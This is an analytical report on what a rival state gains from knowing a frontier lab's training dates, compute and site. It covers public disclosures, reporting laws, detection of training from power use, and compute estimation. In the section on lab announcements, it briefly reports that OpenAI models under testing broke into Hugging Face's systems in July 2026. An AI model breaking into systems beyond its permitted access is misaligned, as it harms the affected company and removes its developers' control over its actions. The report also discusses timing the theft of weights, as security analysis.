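# What a rival state gains from knowing a lab's training schedule and scale

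## Training schedules and the value of knowing one

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, and only a few companies, the frontier labs, build them. A lab produces each model in a training run, a continuous computation on many thousands of specialised chips, with a start date, an end date and a total amount of computing. Labs tend to regard a run's schedule and scale as commercially sensitive. Competing companies and rival governments would like to know both, and the governments can try to infer them from public statements, satellite images and electricity use, or use spies to obtain them.

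A rival state that knew a lab's training schedule and scale could forecast when the next model would appear and how good it would be. It could also time an attempt to steal the model, adjust its own spending on AI, or decide whether to disrupt the training run. How much the knowledge would help depends on what the lab has on a given date and what the rival would have done anyway.

### From plan to release

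In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run. It places planning and the allocation of computing before that date, and expects the developer to have estimated by then how much computing the run will use in total. Before the run starts, the lab has a schedule, a collection of data, a claim on a cluster of chips and the results of small experiments, but no part of the model itself.

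A lab decides much about a training run in advance. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) shows this in an unusually full account of six open models from a group at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Pre-training takes most of the computing, so the team made its main choices beforehand, using small models. It fitted a rule for how large the adjustments to a model of a given size should be. It also chose the mixture of training text by the test scores it predicted for full-size models, so a plan of this kind already contains a forecast of what the finished model will do.

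Then pre-training starts. The model processes an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of every connection in the network. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The weights exist from the first day but are worth very little early on.

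Hardware faults are routine at this scale, so the lab regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. *K2-Horizon* describes saving one about every 250 steps, or some 1,800 over the 450,000 pre-training steps of the team's largest model. The team deleted most of them to save space, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps. A checkpoint normally also stores the running state of the training algorithm, but training can continue without it. Roughly halfway through, the team discarded that state, changed the mixture of text and continued from the weights alone.

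The setbacks described in the same account were not ruinous, but they show that a planned end date is only an estimate, even for the lab. The K2 engineers rewound the run to an earlier checkpoint 40 times, mostly after a sudden jump in the model's error. The deepest rewind lost 4,217 steps, about 2% of the phase in which it happened. At one point, the run restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times before a deeper rewind got it through.

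Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge that is not yet fit to sell. Post-training makes it useful through further training on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. For the largest K2 model, post-training took 13.3 days of running time, not counting the gaps in which the team prepared data or waited for chips. That figure is not a reliable guide to a frontier lab's schedule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training and to extra computing at the time of use. It also describes developers alternating between training and testing until the model meets their specification, which means that post-training has no firm end date.

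A lab may use a finished model internally before anyone outside sees it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, builds on Stix and others' definition of internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. This can be temporary or permanent. Outsiders know little about systems at this stage, and a rival that waits for product announcements may learn of a model well after the lab has begun to benefit from it.

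In the last stage, release, the lab combines the model with other components, such as a chat interface, content filters and web access, and opens the result to customers. A rival can then measure the model's capability by using it, and can train its own model on the released model's answers, a technique called distillation. Some developers also publish the weights (those of the largest K2 model fill 758 gigabytes), so a rival has no need to steal them. Other developers sell only access and keep the weights in the lab.

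### Start, end, size and site

A rival might learn when a training run starts, when it ends, how big it is and where it takes place. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, discusses these as facts that labs could disclose to the public or to their home governments before a run. He is interested in safety and in giving regulators and testers time to prepare, but his account of why companies hesitate to disclose these facts also works as a list of what a rival gains.

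Belfield argues that the dates could help competitors predict when a product will appear, how well it will perform and what it cost, and that they might then change their own plans to beat it. For a state that wants to steal the model, the start date also shows when weights begin to exist, and the end of pre-training shows when the base model is complete. The size of the run could help a rival estimate performance and cost. The location could also help it estimate cost, and might expose the cluster to attack. Belfield thinks the worry about attack will fade, because very large clusters are hard to hide and a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for a frontier training run. The economic claim looks weaker now that models use far more computing to answer a question, which gives a lab another reason to fill a large site. A rival that can see the site may therefore not know whether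 a training run is under way there.

The size of a run means its training compute, the total arithmetic done in the run. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. For many language models, a good approximation is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (the word fragments of its training text). The largest K2 model uses 23.6 billion parameters for each token and processed 15.1 trillion tokens in pre-training, so that stage took roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a fifth of the 10^25 FLOP above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

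A training run's computing total depends partly on convention. The European Commission asks developers to count, as a general rule, all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes generating private synthetic training text, even text the developer discards. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any older model from which the new one was distilled. An outsider working from a site's electricity use will struggle to separate the counted computing from the rest, and two honest estimates of the same run can differ for that reason alone.

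The four facts also overlap, so a rival that has some of them can often work out the rest. The Commission gives the relation for hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip and U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the run achieves. For example, a hypothetical 100-day run on 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, would use about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. A rival that knows the site, its chips and the run's start and end dates can estimate C without a leak, with an error that depends only on how well it can estimate U.

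A rival that knows only when a training run started can also put a rough outer bound on when it will end. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, finds from 38 models that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a lab that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. This limit is uncertain, with an interval of 6 to 14 months, and the trend reaches it between August 2025 and September 2029, with a middle estimate of May 2027.

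### When a fact is worth having

Learning a secret feels like a gain in itself. For a decision-maker it is a gain only if it can change a decision. The value of information is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by deciding after learning a fact instead of before. With C(a) for the cost of an action a, and e for whatever the rival learns, the definition reads:

$$V = \min_a E[C(a)] \; - \; E\big[\min_a E[C(a) \mid e]\big]$$

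The left-hand term is the expected cost if the rival makes its best choice now. The right-hand term is the expected cost if it learns e first and then makes its best choice.

Suppose a rival state thinks it 30% likely that a lab's next model will bring a large jump in capability. The rival can wait or start its own crash programme, which costs 20 and halves the damage from a jump. The figures are invented and the units do not matter.

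| | Jump | No jump |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 |
| Start the crash programme | 70 (50 + 20) | 20 |

If the rival has to decide now, its expected loss is 30 if it waits (30% of 100) and 35 if it starts the programme (the certain 20 plus 30% of 50), so it waits. If it could first learn whether the jump was coming, it would start the programme only when it was, losing 70 in that case and nothing otherwise. Its expected loss would then be 21 (30% of 70), so the information is worth 9.

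If public evidence raised the probability of a jump to 90% before any spy reported, waiting would cost 90 on average and the programme 65, so the rival would start the programme. Knowing the truth would lower the average cost to 63, a gain of just 2, because it would only spare the rival an unnecessary programme in the one case in ten where no jump comes. Information is worth most when the two options have the same average cost. In this example that happens at a probability of 40%, where knowing the truth would save 12.

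Knowing a lab's training schedule and scale gives a rival evidence about a jump, but not certainty. Suppose four in five jumps come from a very large run, but three in ten runs that bring no jump are also very large. Starting from the original 30%, news of a very large run raises the probability of a jump to 53%, and the rival starts its programme; news of a smaller run lowers it to 11%, and the rival waits. The average cost is 27, so knowing the size of the run is worth 3, a third of what knowing the truth would be worth. If the link between size and capability were much looser, the news might move the probability only to 34% or 26%. The rival would wait in both cases, so the news would be worth nothing. It would also be worth nothing if public evidence had already raised the probability to 90%, because even news of a smaller run would leave it at 72%, well above the point where starting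 the programme is worthwhile.

The general result behind these sums is a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out the proof that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, and that its value is zero only if every possible result would lead to the same act or the decision-maker is already sure of the result. It also reports an unpublished note from the 1920s in which Frank Ramsey considered choices that can vary continuously. For these choices, any relevant evidence has some value because each shift in probability slightly changes the best choice. News too weak to make a rival state start a crash programme may therefore still justify a slightly larger research budget.

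Good's theorem rests on assumptions that espionage may not meet. The information must be free, whereas spying costs money and risks exposure. It must also arrive before the rival has to act, so learning a start date after the model's release cannot help it prepare. And getting the information must not change what is being investigated. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it. A lab that notices a rival's interest can change its dates, publish false ones or tighten its security. The abstract of *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* identifies this as a main difference from ordinary decisions, since competitors are part of the environment and may change in response to the inquiry. Good's guarantee therefore does not automatically hold against an opponent who can react, and a clumsy inquiry could leave the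 rival worse off than if it had not inquired.

The value of each use of schedule and scale depends on what the rival would do differently if it knew them, and how much of that it could do from public information alone. Lab announcements, regulators' reporting rules and independent trackers' estimates all shape the rival's estimates before it learns any secret. The secret is worth only as much as it improves on the decision the rival would have made from those sources. A state that would build up its own AI industry at full speed whatever the lab did gains nothing for that decision by learning the exact date of the run, though the date might still matter to its spies.

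## What is already public about training runs

A rival state that reads company filings and the technology press already knows a good deal about the largest training runs. Labs and their suppliers often name the site and sometimes the number of chips, and labs often describe a model's capability in broad terms before they release it. Exact start dates are harder to find, and so are FLOP totals for closed models, whose weights the lab does not publish.

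| Fact | Published | Estimated by outsiders | Given to governments in confidence | Usually secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Sometimes, as a remark that a model is "in training" | Roughly, from such remarks | Not directly; an EU notice shows only that a large run is planned or under way | The planned date |
| End date | Sometimes, by executives or through press reports of internal memos | Roughly | Training time, if the EU asks for it | The lab's current forecast of the end |
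| Training compute | By some developers that also publish their weights; closed labs sometimes give a chip count | For many earlier models | The total, if the EU asks for it | The total for closed models of 2026 |
| Site | Often | Yes, including its power capacity | Formerly in the US, under an order of 2023 | What the site is computing on a given day |
| Expected capability | In broad terms | From size and past trends | Sometimes, voluntarily | Predicted and interim test scores |

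### What labs and their suppliers announce

The most detailed recent account of a frontier lab's schedule came from OpenAI after an accident in July 2026, when models it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run was still on hold (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 18 August 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the large run had restarted on 28 August. The company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

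Anyone who read these posts learned which stage of training the run belonged to and where it ranked among OpenAI's plans. Readers also learned the date the run restarted four days after it happened, so a spy who reported the restart the same day would have gained his government only four days. The posts didn't include the run's number of chips, FLOP total or expected end date, so a rival still had reason to look for those.

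Some information about Astra's capabilities also became public before its release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 7 August it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met that threshold, meaning that with the right tools the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, so for almost four weeks a rival could use public information alone to raise its estimate of a jump in this one field.

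OpenAI said at launch that Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) at its Stargate site in Texas, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* relays a similar figure from a post by the head of Nvidia, which supplied the GPUs. Huang also mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online. Second-hand figures like these need some caution, because the article's headline counts GPUs while its text counts server racks. A rack of the type Huang named holds 72 GPUs, so the two readings differ by a factor of 72. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given the figure in GPUs.

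The number and type of chips roughly give two of the four terms in the formula for training compute, N and H, but not the run's length or utilisation. Even N may be uncertain, since Epoch AI believes a developer can add newly bought chips mid-run with some engineering effort.

Executives also mention training runs in progress, though it can be hard to tell which model they mean. On 12 March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference that the company was using its site in Abilene, Texas, to train what he hoped would be the best model in the world. *GPT 6*, a page on the independent website LifeArchitect.ai, records the remark and says it probably refers to GPT-6. But OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* later said the company had trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, on Nvidia's GB200 systems, and Altman's remark fits that model at least as well.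 A rival that used the remark to date the start of GPT-6's training could have planned around the wrong run.

Information about training runs sometimes comes from staff. In March 2026 Altman told employees in an internal memo that OpenAI had finished pre-training a model codenamed Spud and expected to have a "very strong model" in a few weeks. The news site The Information reported this, and The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* repeated it. The end of pre-training is one of the dates a would-be thief would most like to know, and a rival could learn it from the press. OpenAI was also closing its video app, Sora, to free computing capacity for Spud and other priorities, and a rival could have noticed the closure without the memo.

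Elon Musk, who runs xAI, the lab that makes the Grok models, announces such dates himself. On 18 July 2026 he wrote on X that the upcoming Grok 4.6, which has 2 trillion parameters, would probably finish its initial training the following week. By the next morning, the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome) had reported this in Chinese in *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段* (2026). The article added that Musk had announced in May that the 1.5-trillion-parameter base of the previous version had finished training, with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to follow. Musk's July post gave a date and a model size in advance, but these aren't enough to calculate a FLOP total. The usual rule also requires the number of training tokens and the number of parameters the model uses for each token, which may be much smaller than the headline figure.

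How useful such announcements are to a rival depends on who makes them and where. In late 2025 Musk told an investment conference that Grok 5 was in training, would have 6 trillion parameters and would launch in early 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. In May 2026 SpaceX, which now owns the Grok models, wrote in the prospectus for its stock-market flotation that Grok 5 "is currently being trained at COLOSSUS II", a data centre in Memphis (quoted in Willison (2026)). A company risks lawsuits if it misleads investors in a prospectus, so a rival can put more weight on this sentence than on a post on X. But Grok 5 had by then been described as "in training" for at least half a year, and the phrase could have covered a restart or a change of plan, so an observer could not work out an end date from it.

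The same prospectus disclosed that Anthropic, a competitor, had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing capacity at two of its data centres, and that the capacity would build up during May and June 2026. A rival learns from this where some of Anthropic's computing takes place and when the capacity became available, but not whether Anthropic uses the chips to train models or to answer customers' questions.

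Companies also leave some information out of their public filings. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that SpaceX removed a cost figure before it filed. The first two clusters at Colossus II had cost $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. PitchBook, a financial data company, had reviewed an earlier draft and published the figure. The version SpaceX filed and the amended one, SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), are both public on the US securities regulator's website.

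Meta has disclosed more about its training plans than about their timing. Fortune's *Meta unveils Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta described Muse Spark, its April 2026 model, as small by design and as a test of its architecture and training method before it scaled up. A rival can therefore expect a larger run but cannot tell when it will happen. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced a new one-gigawatt data centre in El Paso, Texas, and said that a significant portion of Meta's computing would go to training models, growing the core business and delivering new products. He did not say how much would go to training alone, and his opening remarks gave neither the date nor the size of any run. Meta's capital spending, $31.1 billion in that quarter, is a poor guide to the size of its next language model because Meta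 also trains models that choose advertisements and posts for its apps, and Zuckerberg raised the possibility of selling computing to other companies.

Documents that labs publish with a finished model contain smaller clues. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, names the company's own TPU chips as the training hardware. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gives March 2025 as the cutoff for the internet data in the training mix. After the release, an outsider could therefore infer that some of the training took place in the few months before it.

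Developers that give away their weights tend to be much more open, and several of the best known are Chinese. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3 listed a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, about 2.8 million chip-hours, 14.8 trillion tokens and 37 billion parameters used for each token. Dividing the chip-hours by the number of chips gives about 57 days of training on the full cluster, and the six-times rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. The report came out with the model, so it could help a competitor judge DeepSeek's efficiency but not prepare for the release.

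### How outsiders fill the gaps

Independent trackers combine these pieces of information into estimates. Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,700 models, which lists training compute and training time where it can establish them. A tracker can estimate a run's compute from the model's parameters and training tokens, or from the hardware, the duration and an assumed utilisation. When it can do neither, it can compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows, but this method is much weaker.

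Both of the better ways to estimate training compute need facts that closed labs have mostly stopped publishing. There seems to be no well-founded public estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026. An outsider can estimate Astra's compute from the launch figures only by assuming how long the run lasted, and doubling that duration doubles the estimate. A lab's records of a run's length and utilisation would therefore be worth more to a rival now than when trackers could estimate the compute of most large models from published papers.

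Data centres are easier to track than models because they are visible from outside. Epoch AI tracks the largest with satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Cooling equipment is particularly useful because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so cooling capacity limits how much power a site can use. Analysts can count the cooling units from above, estimate the site's power, and work out how many chips of a given type the building could hold.

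A rival can also use estimates of this kind to check companies' claims. In January 2026 Musk described Colossus 2 as the world's first gigawatt training cluster and promised 1.5 gigawatts by April, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk's xAI brings 1GW Colossus 2 AI training cluster online*. A rival could check both figures by counting the site's cooling units.

Observers cannot tell from a power figure whether a training run is under way. Inside information adds most on this point, because the building's location is already public.

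### What the law makes labs tell governments

The EU has the strongest reporting requirement for the size of a training run. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Labs allocate computing in advance, so the notice can be due before training is complete, but it doesn't have to include a schedule. The threshold is low by current standards. The hypothetical 100-day run on 100,000 chips described earlier would exceed it 35 times, so a rival would learn almost nothing about scale from news that a frontier lab had filed a notice.

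The EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model to record its training compute, training time and energy use, and to give the record to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. Officials must keep the record confidential. The public gets a summary of the model's training content and a list of the models that the Commission classes as posing systemic risk, but no training dates or compute totals.

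California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model they release. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and regularly send it a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use. Those summaries are exempt from public-records requests. None of these duties requires a developer to give notice that a training run is starting, though officials who read a summary could learn that a lab was already using a model nobody outside it had seen.

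New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It too focuses on safety plans and incidents rather than training schedules.

The United States briefly required companies to report large training runs to the federal government. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, covered any ongoing or planned training above 10^26 operations and the steps companies took to protect it. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their location and total computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making these reports quarterly and extending them to runs planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finalized the proposal.

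Since then, the US government has depended more on what labs choose to tell it. In August 2026 OpenAI voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay Astra, according to a White House official who spoke to Axios. The delay was already public, so the official revealed nothing new by confirming it, but the remark shows how directly information can pass from a lab to a government and then to a reporter.

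A confidential filing spreads a start date from a few dozen engineers and managers to officials, their technical staff and their computer systems. A spy needs to compromise only the least secure of these people and systems. The filing adds little risk if the lab already guards the date badly, as OpenAI's memo about Spud suggests sometimes happens. The risk also depends on what the filing contains. A notice that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP is hardly worth stealing, but a quarterly list of every large run planned by every American lab would have been a very attractive target.

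### Belfield's case for telling more

Belfield would have labs disclose more, and earlier, than any of these laws now requires. He starts from a promise that sixteen companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 to assess the risks of their frontier models before and during training. They also promised to be open about how they did so, unless openness would increase risk or give away commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. Even then, they should share the details with trusted parties such as their home governments. Belfield's list of what labs should disclose before a run starts begins with the expected start and end dates and the expected compute.

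His main argument is that knowing when a training run will end helps people prepare. Governments used to learn of a powerful new model from the company's blog post, and a government taken by surprise may do too little or overreact. If the public institutes that test models for dangerous abilities knew the end date, they could have staff ready when training finishes, which might even shorten the testing. Police forces, schools and job centres could prepare too, which is why he wants the dates made public, not just given to a ministry.

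Disclosure would also make labs easier to check. Scaling laws relate a run's duration, compute and amount of data to the capability that the lab expects, so these figures should be consistent with each other. Outsiders can have more confidence in each figure if they are, and a government knows to ask questions if they are not. But a foreign intelligence service can make the same check, and a stolen estimate of a model's capability becomes more credible if it agrees with a published compute total.

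Belfield considers three objections. He dismisses the burden of paperwork because a lab already has all this information, and writing it down costs very little compared with the run. He takes the worry about competitors more seriously but does not settle it, asking companies and governments to weigh the commercial harm against a public benefit he calls substantial. He adds that competition law should not prevent disclosure, because a company that informs the public or a government is not making a private deal with its competitors.

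The remaining objection is security, which he addresses by giving the public less detail than the home government. The public could learn that a lab considers its protection good enough to meet its commitments, while the home government could learn what level of security the lab has reached and what steps it has taken with its buildings, staff and networks. He would treat a cluster's location similarly if full publication raised the risk of attack. Labs should also tell the public how they will monitor a model during training, but leave out anything that would expose a weakness.

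Belfield considers only commercial harm from publishing dates and compute, and does not apply the security objection to them. That is reasonable if the rival is a company. But a rival state may also want to steal the weights, and knowing when pre-training ends is useful for that. His test of whether publication would "increase risk" would then apply to the end date too. A lab could address this by publishing a rough quarter and giving the exact date only to the home government, which would still let schools and job centres prepare.

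The home government can also use the exact date of a training run. Belfield suggests that national cyber agencies could use advance information to help deter and prevent espionage, or sabotage of the training data and the cluster. An agency with a limited number of specialists cannot watch every lab closely all year, but it could use the dates to decide when to send them, just as a rival could use them to time a theft.

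The information helps only if it reaches an agency that can act on it. The European Commission can ask an American lab for its training time and compute, but it cannot guard a data centre in Texas. The American agencies that could guard it lost their general right to advance notice when the 2023 executive order was revoked. Unless a lab volunteers its dates, they may have to follow the run through press reports and satellite images, much as a foreign government does.

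## Estimating a run's compute and the model's capability

To forecast a lab's next model, a government watching from outside has to establish that a training run is under way, estimate how much compute it uses, and infer from that how capable the model will be. An error in one step carries over into the next. The last step has become less reliable since late 2024, when labs began to get large gains from reinforcement learning on models of modest size.

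### Telling whether a run is under way

A large training run's power use rises and falls about once a second, as the chips calculate at close to full power and then draw less while they exchange results. Inference, the work of answering users' questions, has no such regular cycle, because requests of different lengths arrive and finish all the time. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether an inspector could detect the training cycle with a single power meter on a whole data centre.

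The beat is hard to follow because it drifts. A cycle can't finish until the slowest chip does, so an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours. A test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady beat, but only 59% when the beat drifted slightly. The team therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that tracks a faint signal as its frequency changes. On five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of the runs that the operator had not tried to hide, at every level of drift tested, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

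At that rate, a site that only ran inference would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues also combined a full day of recordings into a single result, which gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. This day-long test still detected 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise they found. In small-scale training, that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same outcome.

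All the recordings came from a computer simulation. Its training part uses figures from published measurements, but nobody could check the simulation against power recordings of whole facilities, because companies keep those private. The team had to write its own model for inference and has not compared it with measured data.

Installing the meter is a bigger obstacle for a rival state. Kimpson and colleagues designed the method for inspectors enforcing an international agreement, who would own the meter and seal it against tampering. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%, so hourly billing records would not show the beat. A foreign state would not normally have such a meter on another country's data centre, and without one it cannot use the method to learn a start date.

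Even an inspector with the right meter would learn only that the load has a regular cycle. Bulk inference jobs can produce such a cycle too, and the method does not measure the size of a run. The simulations also left out large-scale reinforcement learning, whose power use may look more like inference because the model spends much of its time generating answers. Equipment that smooths a site's load for the electricity grid could also flatten the cycle, even if no one intended to hide it.

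A site's total power draw is easier to learn than its second-by-second pattern. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a taxonomy of ways to enforce AI agreements, a utility can see a steady load of 10 megawatts (MW), about what 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospital campuses also draw heavy, steady loads. So do cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has counted 137, some using up to 500 MW. The size of the load therefore does not identify a site as an AI data centre. An observer also needs the utility's cooperation to see the load, and a site that generates its own power off the grid does not appear in the utility's records.

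A rival can use satellite images to find data centres without anyone's cooperation. The taxonomy cites a test in which an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed only smaller ones. Frontier training sites are far larger than that and companies often announce them, so a rival seldom has to search for them. It does have to look at the right site, though, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that the sites in Epoch AI's public catalogue hold only about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Once the rival has found a site, the site's total power sets an upper limit on the size of any run there.

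### From power to training compute

A rival that knows how much power a run uses can convert it into a number of chips, and the number of chips into training compute. With P for the run's power and p for the power each chip accounts for, the earlier formula becomes:

C = (P / p) × H × U × L

As before, H is the peak speed of each chip, U is utilisation and L is the length of the run in seconds.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes the methods behind its model database, gives a rule for p, the power per chip. An H100 uses 700 watts at full load. A server with eight of them draws 10.2 kilowatts (kW), 1.82 times as much as the chips alone, and cooling and other building equipment add about 8%, bringing the total to roughly 1.4 kW per chip. Koopmanschap and Barten's round figure implies 1 kW, so a rival that used it would get an estimate 40% higher.

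The H100's peak speed is 989 teraFLOP/s (989 × 10^12 operations a second) in the 16-bit number format that labs have commonly used for training, according to Nvidia's specifications. The company lists about double that figure on its data sheet, but the higher speed applies only when half the numbers on one side of a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip. A rival that used the listed figure would roughly double its estimate of the run's compute.

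At 1.4 kW per chip, a 100 MW site can run about 71,000 H100s. If all of them are used for one 90-day training run at 40% utilisation, the total is about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, a little over twice the threshold in California's law. The table shows how much this estimate changes under other reasonable assumptions, with power fixed at 100 MW and duration at 90 days.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
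| Share of the site used for the run | Half | All | All |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Chips | H100 | H100 | Newer, with twice the speed per watt |
| Number format | 16-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit, at twice the speed |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 8 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 |

The highest estimate is 13 times the lowest. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A rival that knew only the power and length of the hypothetical run could not tell whether it used a sixth of Grok 4's compute or more than twice as much.

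The utilisation range comes from Epoch AI, which regards 30% to 50% as typical of large distributed runs. The evidence for such figures is thin, since Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models when it looked for a trend in utilisation.

The share of the site used for the run is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports, based on press accounts, that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, with the rest divided between inference and training finished models. A flagship site may devote a larger share of its computing to one run than the company as a whole does, but half is still a plausible guess. The share is even harder to estimate for a larger site, which could hold several big runs at once. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis at 1.5 million H100s, about 20 times the number of chips in the example.

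Newer chips do more arithmetic for the same electricity. According to Nvidia's specifications, its GB200 systems, which OpenAI has used at Abilene, do a little under twice as much arithmetic per watt as the H100. A rival can often learn from the press or company filings which chips a site has, so this is probably the easiest of the four assumptions to check.

The lab chooses the number format in its software, and nobody can see that choice from outside. Chips work faster on shorter numbers. The published peak speed of Nvidia's older A100 doubles from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, but real gains can be smaller. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports a measured speed-up of only about 25% on an A100. If the same held for the chips in the example, the highest estimate would fall to about 7 × 10^26 FLOP and the range would narrow from a factor of 13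 to about 8.

Dividing the electricity a run consumed by the energy each operation takes is a poor way to estimate its compute, because the energy per operation varies widely. In experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, a 16-bit operation on the same chip took between 1.1 and 2.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. Switching from the most to the least demanding number format cut the energy per operation about thirteenfold. They conclude that energy use alone sets only weak limits on the possible amount of computation.

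Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. An error of a factor of 13 is therefore equivalent to about 1.6 years of growth, or between 1.4 and 1.9 years given Epoch AI's interval of fourfold to sixfold annual growth. A rival that estimated compute from power alone might mistake an ordinary run for one from the next generation of models.

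The range in the table overstates the uncertainty, since all four assumptions would have to be wrong in the same direction to reach either end. If each range is a 90% interval and the errors are independent, the errors partly cancel and the combined interval spans a factor of 3.7.

Exact dates would remove little of this error, because the table already treats the run's 90-day length as known. A rival that knew only the months in which the run began and ended might estimate its length at anywhere from 60 to 120 days, which would double the full range to a factor of 27. If the errors are independent, the interval would widen from a factor of 3.7 to 4.4. By that estimate, learning the exact dates would remove an error equal to about six weeks of growth in training compute.

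A chip count is more useful than a power figure. If the rival knows the number and type of chips in the run, it doesn't have to convert from power, and only utilisation and the number format remain uncertain. The full range of the compute estimate narrows from a factor of 13 to a factor of 3.3. OpenAI published a chip count for Astra, but only at launch, too late to help anyone forecast the model.

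Epoch AI similarly grades its own estimates. If a developer has reported everything about the hardware except utilisation, Epoch AI marks its estimate "confident" and expects it to be within a factor of 3 of the true value. Where it must make further assumptions, it allows a factor of 10. Its estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the run, so it gets the lowest grade, which allows a factor of 31.

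### From compute to a forecast of capability

To go from training compute to capability, forecasters have traditionally started with a scaling law. The best known dates from 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

$$\text{loss} = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{n^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{d^{0.28}}$$

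Loss is the model's average error when it predicts the next token, n is the number of parameters and d is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 represents the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms shrink as the model gets larger and as it trains on more text. The team found that to get the lowest loss from its compute, a lab should increase parameters and training tokens together, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. It tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters, which outperformed an earlier DeepMind model four times its size that had used about the same compute.

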